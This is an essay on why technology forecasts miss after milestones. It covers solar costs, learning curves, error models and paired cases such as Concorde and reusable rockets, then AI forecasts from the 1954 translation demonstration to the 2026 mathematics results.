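Many people predicted that this trend would soon hit a physical limit. Gwern suggests that a long exponential trend may be a series of S-shaped curves, because engineers switch to a new technique when the old one levels off, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Sceptics can therefore mistake the limit of one technique for the end of the trend.

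The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005, but it finished in 2003. The next year its American sponsor set goals of a $100,000 genome within five years and a $1,000 genome within ten. Laboratories met the first goal on time and came close to the second. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 24,000-fold from 2001 to 2013. Someone who expected it to halve every two years, as chip costs roughly had, would have predicted a 64-fold fall.

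President Clinton made a much bolder claim about the same milestone when scientists announced the first draft of the genome in June 2000. He said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast, but it hasn't come true yet. The price of sequencing a genome was much weaker evidence of progress towards cures than of progress towards cheaper sequencing.

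### Why solar forecasts were so low

Solar panels were first put to practical use on the satellite Vanguard I in 1958, so the IEA made its forecast half a century after the milestone. By then forecasters had a long record of falling prices to work from, and most expected the fall to slow sharply.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6 per cent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. A solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, and $54 even at 6 per cent a year. At the actual rate, it cost about $20.

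Modellers call these figures projections because they don't intend them as forecasts. Their models look for the cheapest mix of energy sources, and more solar makes solar cheaper, so a model without limits might add panels faster than any real industry could build them. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar could grow and often set a minimum cost for it. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. Way and colleagues note that a 2010 forecast that simply extended the past relationship between cost and production was far more accurate than any model projection made at the time.

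The IEA made a different simplification, according to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. It assumed that yearly solar installations would stay at their current level, and each year it raised the starting point to match the new figures but kept the line flat. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* explains that governments kept increasing their support. China's solar target for 2020 rose from 1.8 gigawatts, set in 2008, to 105 gigawatts, set in 2016. A projection that assumes today's policies will be too low if policies keep getting more generous, so the IEA's error may not reflect exponential growth bias, despite the resemblance. NASA's Mars planners, by contrast, saw their budgets shrink.

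Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out that Greenpeace's projections for solar power were also too low, so dislike of the technology can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters may also have worried about their reputations. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 per cent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar has fallen that much in that time. strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* makes a similar point about forecasters generally. An analyst at an official agency may have more to lose than to gain from a bold forecast, unlike an entrepreneur raising money.

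Forecasts that extended the trend could also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar's growth and estimated that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied just over 8 per cent of electricity, which is only part of energy use, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Farmer and Lafond contrasted their estimate with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar supplies 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. That date now looks much too late, because solar needs only to double its share once more to reach 16 per cent, and its output has more than doubled since 2022.

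### Learning curves

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building aircraft fell by a regular percentage each time cumulative production doubled. As a formula:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a sets the starting cost, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

Solar energy production grew by 44 per cent a year for 30 years, according to Way and colleagues, which means it doubled about every 1.9 years. If cumulative production of panels grew at the same rate and each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, the price would have fallen by about 11 per cent a year. Since 1980 it has fallen by an average of about 10 per cent a year. If each doubling had taken four years, the price would have fallen by only about 5 per cent a year.

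Some slowing may have begun. Solar generation rose by about 27 per cent in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants that year at $44 a megawatt-hour, the same figure that PV Tech's *IRENA* (2024) gives for 2023. The 2026 report forecasts that costs will keep falling until 2035, but more slowly. It also says that in many markets borrowing costs now limit renewable power more than the technology does.

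Under a simpler rule, often called a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's rule forecasts only slightly better, and that when one rule misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction. This is expected because the two rules give almost the same forecasts while production grows at a steady rate.

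Under Wright's rule, costs fall as total production grows, so a product that nobody buys stays expensive. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, including prototypes. If each doubling of total production had cut the building cost by 20 per cent, the 350th would have cost about 40 per cent as much to build as the 20th, but cheaper manufacturing would not have reduced the fuel bill. Solar panels, by contrast, had buyers at almost every price, from satellite operators in the 1950s to subsidised households in the 2000s.

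### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost falls), and n is a shock whose standard deviation is K. The shocks accumulate, so after an unusually good year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

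To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the past m years and multiply it by τ. The variance of the error is then:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Inside the brackets, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. The τ²/m term matters more when the horizon is long or the record is short.

The solar panel data included 33 yearly changes, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and the price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. The middle forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. The 95 per cent range runs from that price divided by e^(1.96 × 0.54), which is about 2.9, to that price multiplied by it.

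| Years ahead | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range | Share of variance from misjudging the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.25 to $1.01 | 13% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.87 | 23% |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.02 to $0.59 | 38% |

With only five yearly changes of the same average and spread, the 20-year range would have run from less than a cent to $2.10. After only one success, there are no past changes to average (m is zero), so the method can't produce a forecast.

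The table slightly understates the uncertainty, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. If runs are ignored, panels have about a 1 per cent chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. When Farmer and Lafond allow for runs, the chance is about 5 per cent.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Over more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicts. Beyond 11 years, however, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

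Recent forecasts of energy technology costs were too cautious. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that statistical models came closer than experts to the costs observed in 2019, but that both underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. Co-author Laura Diaz Anadon cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies, so the errors may share a cause.

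Farmer and Lafond's test also leaves out the hardest part of forecasting a new invention, which is predicting whether its costs will fall. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

Studies of adoption have the same limitation. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-shaped curves to 120 technologies and could typically forecast later use to within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its eventual level. But the sample included only technologies that had completed their growth, which would have excluded Concorde. The 90 per cent range for solar energy in 2050 is still wide, from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours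 a year.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) also finds a statistical reason for excessive caution. Standard methods of fitting an S-curve tend to place its ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30 per cent of the curve is visible. Even an unbiased analyst could therefore underestimate a growing technology.

### Pairs with a common starting point

Some successes resemble the disappointments closely enough that comparing them can help identify causes. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke suggested that relay satellites that stay above one spot on Earth might be half a century away. The first reached orbit in 1964, about 30 years earlier. Clarke was writing before anyone had launched a satellite, but the comparison with crewed Mars missions is still useful because both projects could use rockets that governments had already paid for. Telephone companies and broadcasters began paying for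 commercial satellites in 1965, and each satellite earned money by itself. A Mars programme would have spent money for more than a decade before anyone landed. Mars was also far harder, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the early income mattered.

Subsonic and supersonic airliners are a closer match, since the same airlines could buy both. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, suffered two fatal break-ups in 1954 that grounded the fleet, but airlines still ordered other jets soon afterwards. Those jets were faster than propeller aircraft and cheaper per seat. Boeing built 1,574 subsonic 747s. The main difference between subsonic and supersonic airliners was the cost per seat, although the ban on supersonic flight over land hurt only the supersonic ones.

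An idea can fail at first and later succeed, as reusable rockets did. NASA first reused a space shuttle orbiter in 1981, but the shuttle flew too rarely to make reuse cheap, and for decades most satellites went up on single-use rockets. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in March 2017, and in 2024 Falcon 9 rockets made more than 130 flights.

SpaceX first sold the Falcon 9 as an expendable rocket and practised landings with boosters that had already finished a customer's job. A crash therefore cost it little more than its rivals lost on every flight by discarding their boosters. NASA couldn't experiment as freely with the shuttle because it carried a crew on every flight. SpaceX also created its own demand, since its Starlink internet satellites filled about two-thirds of those 2024 flights.

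Farmer and Lafond compare solar power with nuclear power, which entered commercial use at about the same time. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar panels fell more than 2,000-fold. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, so forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar. A factory can make millions of panels a year and change the design as it goes, while builders of nuclear plants get far fewer attempts, each of which takes years.

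### Which features separate the cases

The ratings below are judgements about the years after each milestone. "Sells at each stage" means early versions found buyers, and "measures the target" means the milestone measured what forecasters were predicting.

| Case | Stable funding | Sells at each stage | Measures the target | Fast repetition | Cost falls with scale | Tolerates failure | Legal permission |
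|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts often too cautious, or about right** | | | | | | | |
| Powered flight | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DNA sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solar power | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications satellites | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
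| Subsonic jets | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reusable boosters since 2015 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Forecasts often too optimistic** | | | | | | | |
| Crewed Mars flight | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supersonic airliners | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fusion power | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
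| Space shuttle | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

Falling cost separates the two groups perfectly, but this is partly circular because costs fall with scale only if people buy enough to create that scale. A forecaster can't yet know at the milestone whether they will. Early sales are more useful because they are visible sooner. All seven successes had them, and in the other group only nuclear power clearly did. Fast repetition separates the groups nearly as well. Self-driving cars had it and still took longer than forecast, because a taxi service has to be safe before it can grow.

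Funding predicts success less well than the Mars story might suggest. The shuttle and nuclear power disappointed despite steady support, and early aviation had little money before the war. Legal permission hardly distinguishes the successes from the disappointments, most of which were legal, though a lack of permission may still stop a particular project. Tolerance of failure is more useful for telling them apart, except that subsonic jets succeeded despite deadly crashes and fusion has disappointed even though a failed experiment usually harms nobody.

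*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports some of this. It analysed 1,750 national records of how 112 technologies spread. Smaller, simpler, more standardised and shorter-lived technologies spread faster, while national spending on research had no significant link with speed. But no combination of features explained more than 32 per cent of the variation, and size and lifetime made no clear difference among technologies bought mainly by firms, which include most of those in the table. The study also does not address whether a technology will start to spread, only how fast it spreads once it has.

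Thirteen hand-picked cases can prove very little. If someone assigned seven features by coin toss to only the eight main cases, four from each group, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that at least one feature matched the grouping with no more than one exception. Real ratings are worse than coin tosses in one respect, because the rater already knows how each case turned out and can use "partly" to make a feature fit.

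The Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, fell far short of its inventor's forecast even though its maker had private funding and a factory that could turn out thousands. It went on sale soon after its unveiling in December 2001, and the inventor, Dean Kamen, expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. By September 2006, the company had sold about 23,500 in total.

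## Forecasts made after AI milestones, from 1954 to 2025

AI forecasters have predicted progress both too early and too late, sometimes in the same year. Many of the best-known forecasts from before about 1970 were decades too early. In the early 2020s, forecasters asked to predict AI scores on mathematics tests were years too late, while hospitals kept hiring radiologists despite a famous 2016 forecast that AI would replace them.

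### Translation in "five, perhaps three" years

On 7 January 1954, researchers from IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than 60 sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the newspaper stories that reported both statements.

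The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, and it never had to choose between more than two English equivalents. The Russian root *ugl-*, for instance, can mean "angle" or "coal", and the computer chose between them by checking a code attached to the word's ending. The team included no questions or negatives. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), the rules could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. But the team had written special dictionary codes for the more varied sentences, the ones that most impressed reporters.

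Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and it did in 1956, when the Georgetown group received funds for a full-scale project. The group studied the 1954 method for a few months and then dropped it. In 1962 it still needed people to correct the computer's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations.

ALPAC (1966), a committee advising the American government, saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It cited a test in which people given uncorrected machine translations of physics texts read 21 per cent more slowly, and understood 29 per cent less, than people given human translations. The committee also found little demand, as the government had more translators than it needed. One agency supplied human translations for $16 per 1,000 words, while the Air Force's corrected machine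 translations cost about $36. American agencies then largely stopped funding the research for about 20 years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, faults the committee for ignoring what businesses might need.

ALPAC was right about the near future. In 1977 Canada's weather service began using a computer to translate its forecasts from English into French, a task with a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. If that counts as success, Dostert's timing error was −18 years. People could not translate ordinary web pages for free until the late 1990s, and the results were often poor.

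The 1954 demonstration made good translation look close. It misled people again when ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences beside newer translations and pointed out that the old ones were more readable. The comparison was misleading because the newer programs had to translate articles that nobody had chosen to suit them. Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, correctly told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but he said nobody could know when, which was little help to an agency that had to set a budget.

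### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, a machine meant to learn to recognise shapes. Its light sensors connect at random to a layer of units, which send signals to a response such as "square" or "circle". Units that contribute to a response grow stronger, so similar shapes later tend to produce the same response. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly 85 per cent of the time. Simulations on an IBM computer supported the theory.

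The New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt was more careful in his own article. He placed a spoken-language translator one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and told readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) forecast only a pilot machine in about a year. Rosenblatt showed one to the public in 1960, about a year later than forecast.

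The perceptron's main weakness was mathematical. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on:

- With both lights off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
- With one light on, the answer must be "yes", so each weight is greater than *t*.
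- With both lights on, the total is therefore more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the machine wrongly answers "yes".

No amount of training can fix this. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about such limits, and funding for machines of this type, called neural networks, dwindled to almost nothing.

Networks with more layers avoid this problem, and a team at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes in the late 1980s. But neural networks still needed better hardware and the text and pictures on the internet, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The perceptron was an early step towards modern AI, so it would be unfair to call Rosenblatt's hopes a first-step fallacy. But anyone who expected a talking machine soon after 1958 was half a century too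 early.

### Chess as the core of intelligence

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped write Logic Theorist, a program that in 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. In a November 1957 talk, published in 1958, they made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
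| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra since the 1930s; its importance is debatable |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Some programs won admirers in the 1980s and 1990s, but critics disagreed |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Many psychologists have written such theories, but most theories still take other forms |

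The timing error for chess was −30 years. Chess took so long partly because the number of positions a program must examine grows quickly as it looks further ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one more move ahead for each player multiplies the number of positions by about 1,200. The best shortcuts reduce this factor to about 35. If computers double in speed every two years, they still need about ten years to become 35 times faster.

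Early AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in a separate review of old AI forecasts. They expected a few principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour, which researchers could find in chess and then apply elsewhere. They might have been more doubtful if they had considered the many brilliant chess players who are unexceptional at everything else.

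Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using chips that IBM had designed for chess. Researchers learned little from its victory about how to make a computer translate a page or recognise a cup. The predicted victory came 30 years late. The belief about what it would mean was false, and anyone who still held it in 1997 would have expected general human-level AI to follow soon.

### How common the early optimism was

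In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years to 24.

But some famous quotations exaggerate the optimism. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and some manual work. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains other mistakes, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

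A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes, is a better guide. About 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half were too early by most definitions. But a large minority was cautious, even though the respondents worked in or near the field.

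Some critics were too pessimistic about AI. *AI prediction case study 2* praises Hubert Dreyfus for explaining in 1965 why computers would struggle with ambiguous language, but criticises his suggestion that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His confidence came from rapid improvement in recognising photographs, which had begun when his own group won a contest in 2012.

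By 2020, networks had matched or beaten specialists in several published tests, including one on finding breast cancer in mammograms. Yet American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. That year, Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

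A program that does well in a published test may look for only one disease, may do worse on images from another hospital's scanner, and also needs a regulator's approval. Radiologists do more than read images. Suppose reading takes 40 per cent of their time and a program cuts that in half. Each radiologist can then handle 25 per cent more patients (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If doctors order 25 per cent more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

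Hinton's advice was riskier than his technical forecast. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025 and found plenty of work. For the advice to be right, the programs had to become better than radiologists and hospitals had to replace radiologists with them, both within about nine years.

### Mathematics tests that fell early

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare programs.

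| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems for school pupils | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 percentage points, but it rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. Percentage points exaggerate the surprise somewhat, because scores tend to rise more slowly near 0 and 100 per cent than in between. The odds of a right answer are a fairer measure. The forecasters expected these odds to double, from about 1:13 to about 1:7, but they doubled almost four times, to about even.

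The whole surprise came from one model, Minerva, which Google announced in the last days before the deadline and which scored 50.3 per cent. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the best published score would have been 6.9 per cent, and the forecasts would have been slightly too high. The longer-range forecasts are therefore more informative. The forecasters expected a score above 50 per cent in 2025, so their timing error was about +3 years.

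Progress was slower than expected only on the altered images. That test comes closest to measuring reliability, because it shows whether a program still works when someone tries to make it fail.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament for experts in AI and other fields and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The superforecasters' middle estimate had been 2035 and the experts' 2030, so their timing errors were +10 and +5 years.

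The superforecasters also underestimated scores on three other AI benchmarks, including MATH. On average they gave the four outcomes a probability of about 10 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent from the experts. The four errors are better seen as a failure to foresee one large development, because improvements in the same kind of language model raised all the scores. The superforecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did.

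*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The mathematics results fit that description, but the altered images and the radiologists' jobs do not.

### What researchers expected in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Contests with cash prizes cover only a few tests. The best record of more general forecasts comes from three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. It ran in May and June 2016, two months after a Google DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

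In the surveys, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
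| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the second survey, and GPT-4 the following March. In the autumn of 2023, researchers gave dates 13 years earlier than in 2022 for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. The 2022 and 2023 surveys provide close to the before-and-after comparison that a study of milestones needs, but the 2023 survey covered more conferences, so some of the change may have come from different people answering.

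Question wording affected the forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In 2016 the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every job were 77 years apart, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, but to be able to replace AI researchers only in 109 years. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 years for every task. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference. Because the answers varied so much with wording and place of study, a 13-year revision is weak evidence of when general human-level AI will arrive.

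Some narrower forecasts from 2016 can already be checked. Respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, which makes the timing error about +25 years. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but robots were still slow at it in 2025.

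Later events therefore support the direction of the 2023 revision for mental work, but not its size. The researchers cut their expected wait for AI that could do everything by about a third, but changed most of their forecasts for specific tasks much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved only about one year earlier on average. The researchers may have changed the task forecasts too little, or a general impression of ChatGPT may have influenced the overall forecast too much.

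### Does the error depend on the target?

Forecasters can also be too optimistic about clear tests. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was 30 years too early, although a chess match is as clear a test as MATH. When a forecast is made seems to matter as well as what it predicts. Researchers in the 1950s had a few slow computers, whereas after 2012 companies rapidly increased the computing power they used to train neural networks. Forecasters who relied on the slower progress of earlier decades were likely to predict dates that were too late.

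Comparing forecasts from the same period removes some of that difference. In 2016 AI researchers were about 25 years too cautious about the Putnam, while Hinton was too bold about radiology. The reason may be that the two targets require different steps after a milestone. A company that wants a high score needs funding and better engineering, but it doesn't need a customer. It can fail repeatedly in private and publish only its best result, and on MATH even getting half the answers wrong was a major success. A hospital can't accept so many failures when treating patients. It also has to pay for the program, and someone has to take responsibility for the program's mistakes.

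Forecasts of general AI are harder to judge. Those whose dates have passed, such as Good's, which gave 1978, were too early. But they were made when forecasters were also too early about chess, so they can't show that people are always too optimistic about general AI. Later surveys gave dates that are still decades away. If AI surpasses people at every task in the 2030s, even the revised date of 2047 will have been too late.

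The evidence on jobs is also thin, because people remember Hinton's remark partly for its failure. Another famous estimate is hard to score. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They estimated what machines would be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear, so the rise in employment by 2023 doesn't refute them.

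Their ranking of occupations looks less sound. They gave lorry drivers a 79 per cent chance of automation and developers of software applications 4 per cent. By 2025 many developers were using AI to write much of their code, while nearly every American lorry still had a driver. Respondents to the 2016 survey similarly forecast that machines would be better than people at driving lorries by 2027 and at retail sales by 2031. Even if engineers meet those dates, haulage firms and shops will still have to decide whether to buy the machines.

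## What the AI milestones of 2026 support

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers are distributed. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million. Alpöge guided the approach, but Anthropic's AI model, Claude, did much of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

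The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without trusting Anthropic or even following the argument.

The proof also shows that a mathematician working with a 2026 model can solve a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years, but it is weaker evidence of how often this works. Better evidence comes from October, when OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Its unreleased model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A success rate of about 9 per cent is astonishing for research problems, but the model still failed on most of the problems it tried.

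The boldest forecast of the season came on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be "as good as the best humans at AI research" within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The main mathematical evidence was OpenAI's 88-hour solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with hundreds of smaller results. Patel had been much more cautious not long before. In July 2025, according to the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and earlier in 2026 Patel would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

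On 25 November, after the proof, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). But he had been naming dates close to 2028 for more than a decade, so the recent proofs can explain only a small part of that forecast.

### Who pays, and for what

Money is currently the strongest of the four links. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter is doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If that continued for three years, companies would be adding about 16 times as much per quarter as now. Spending would grow by less than that, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same amount of computing, but it would still have to grow every year.

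OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the spending. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the capacity coming online this year was for them. AI companies' funding is safer than NASA's was, because it comes from many investors and customers rather than from Congress alone. But investors tend to lose confidence at the same time, and a forecast for 2030 depends on them staying confident for another four years.

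The companies might also slow down on purpose, which Concorde's builders seem unlikely to have wanted. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Demand also looks good. AI has had paying users at every stage, one of the features that separated the earlier successes from the disappointments. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

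How much this helps depends on what is being forecast. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leading models. AI research can justify that price. Between the beginning of summer and the end of August, the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work by themselves) a day each to using over $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Few employers outside AI would spend that on one person's software, so a forecast that AI will do most people's jobs depends much more on falling prices than a forecast that it will do AI research.

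### Why mathematics went first

An unreliable prover can be useful because proofs are easy to check. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Lean rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them. Checkable answers also help in training because developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. Both advantages shrink where results are vague or slow to arrive.

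Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees' work. In October the top-scoring models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call a score of 65 per cent "still a failed task", because a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

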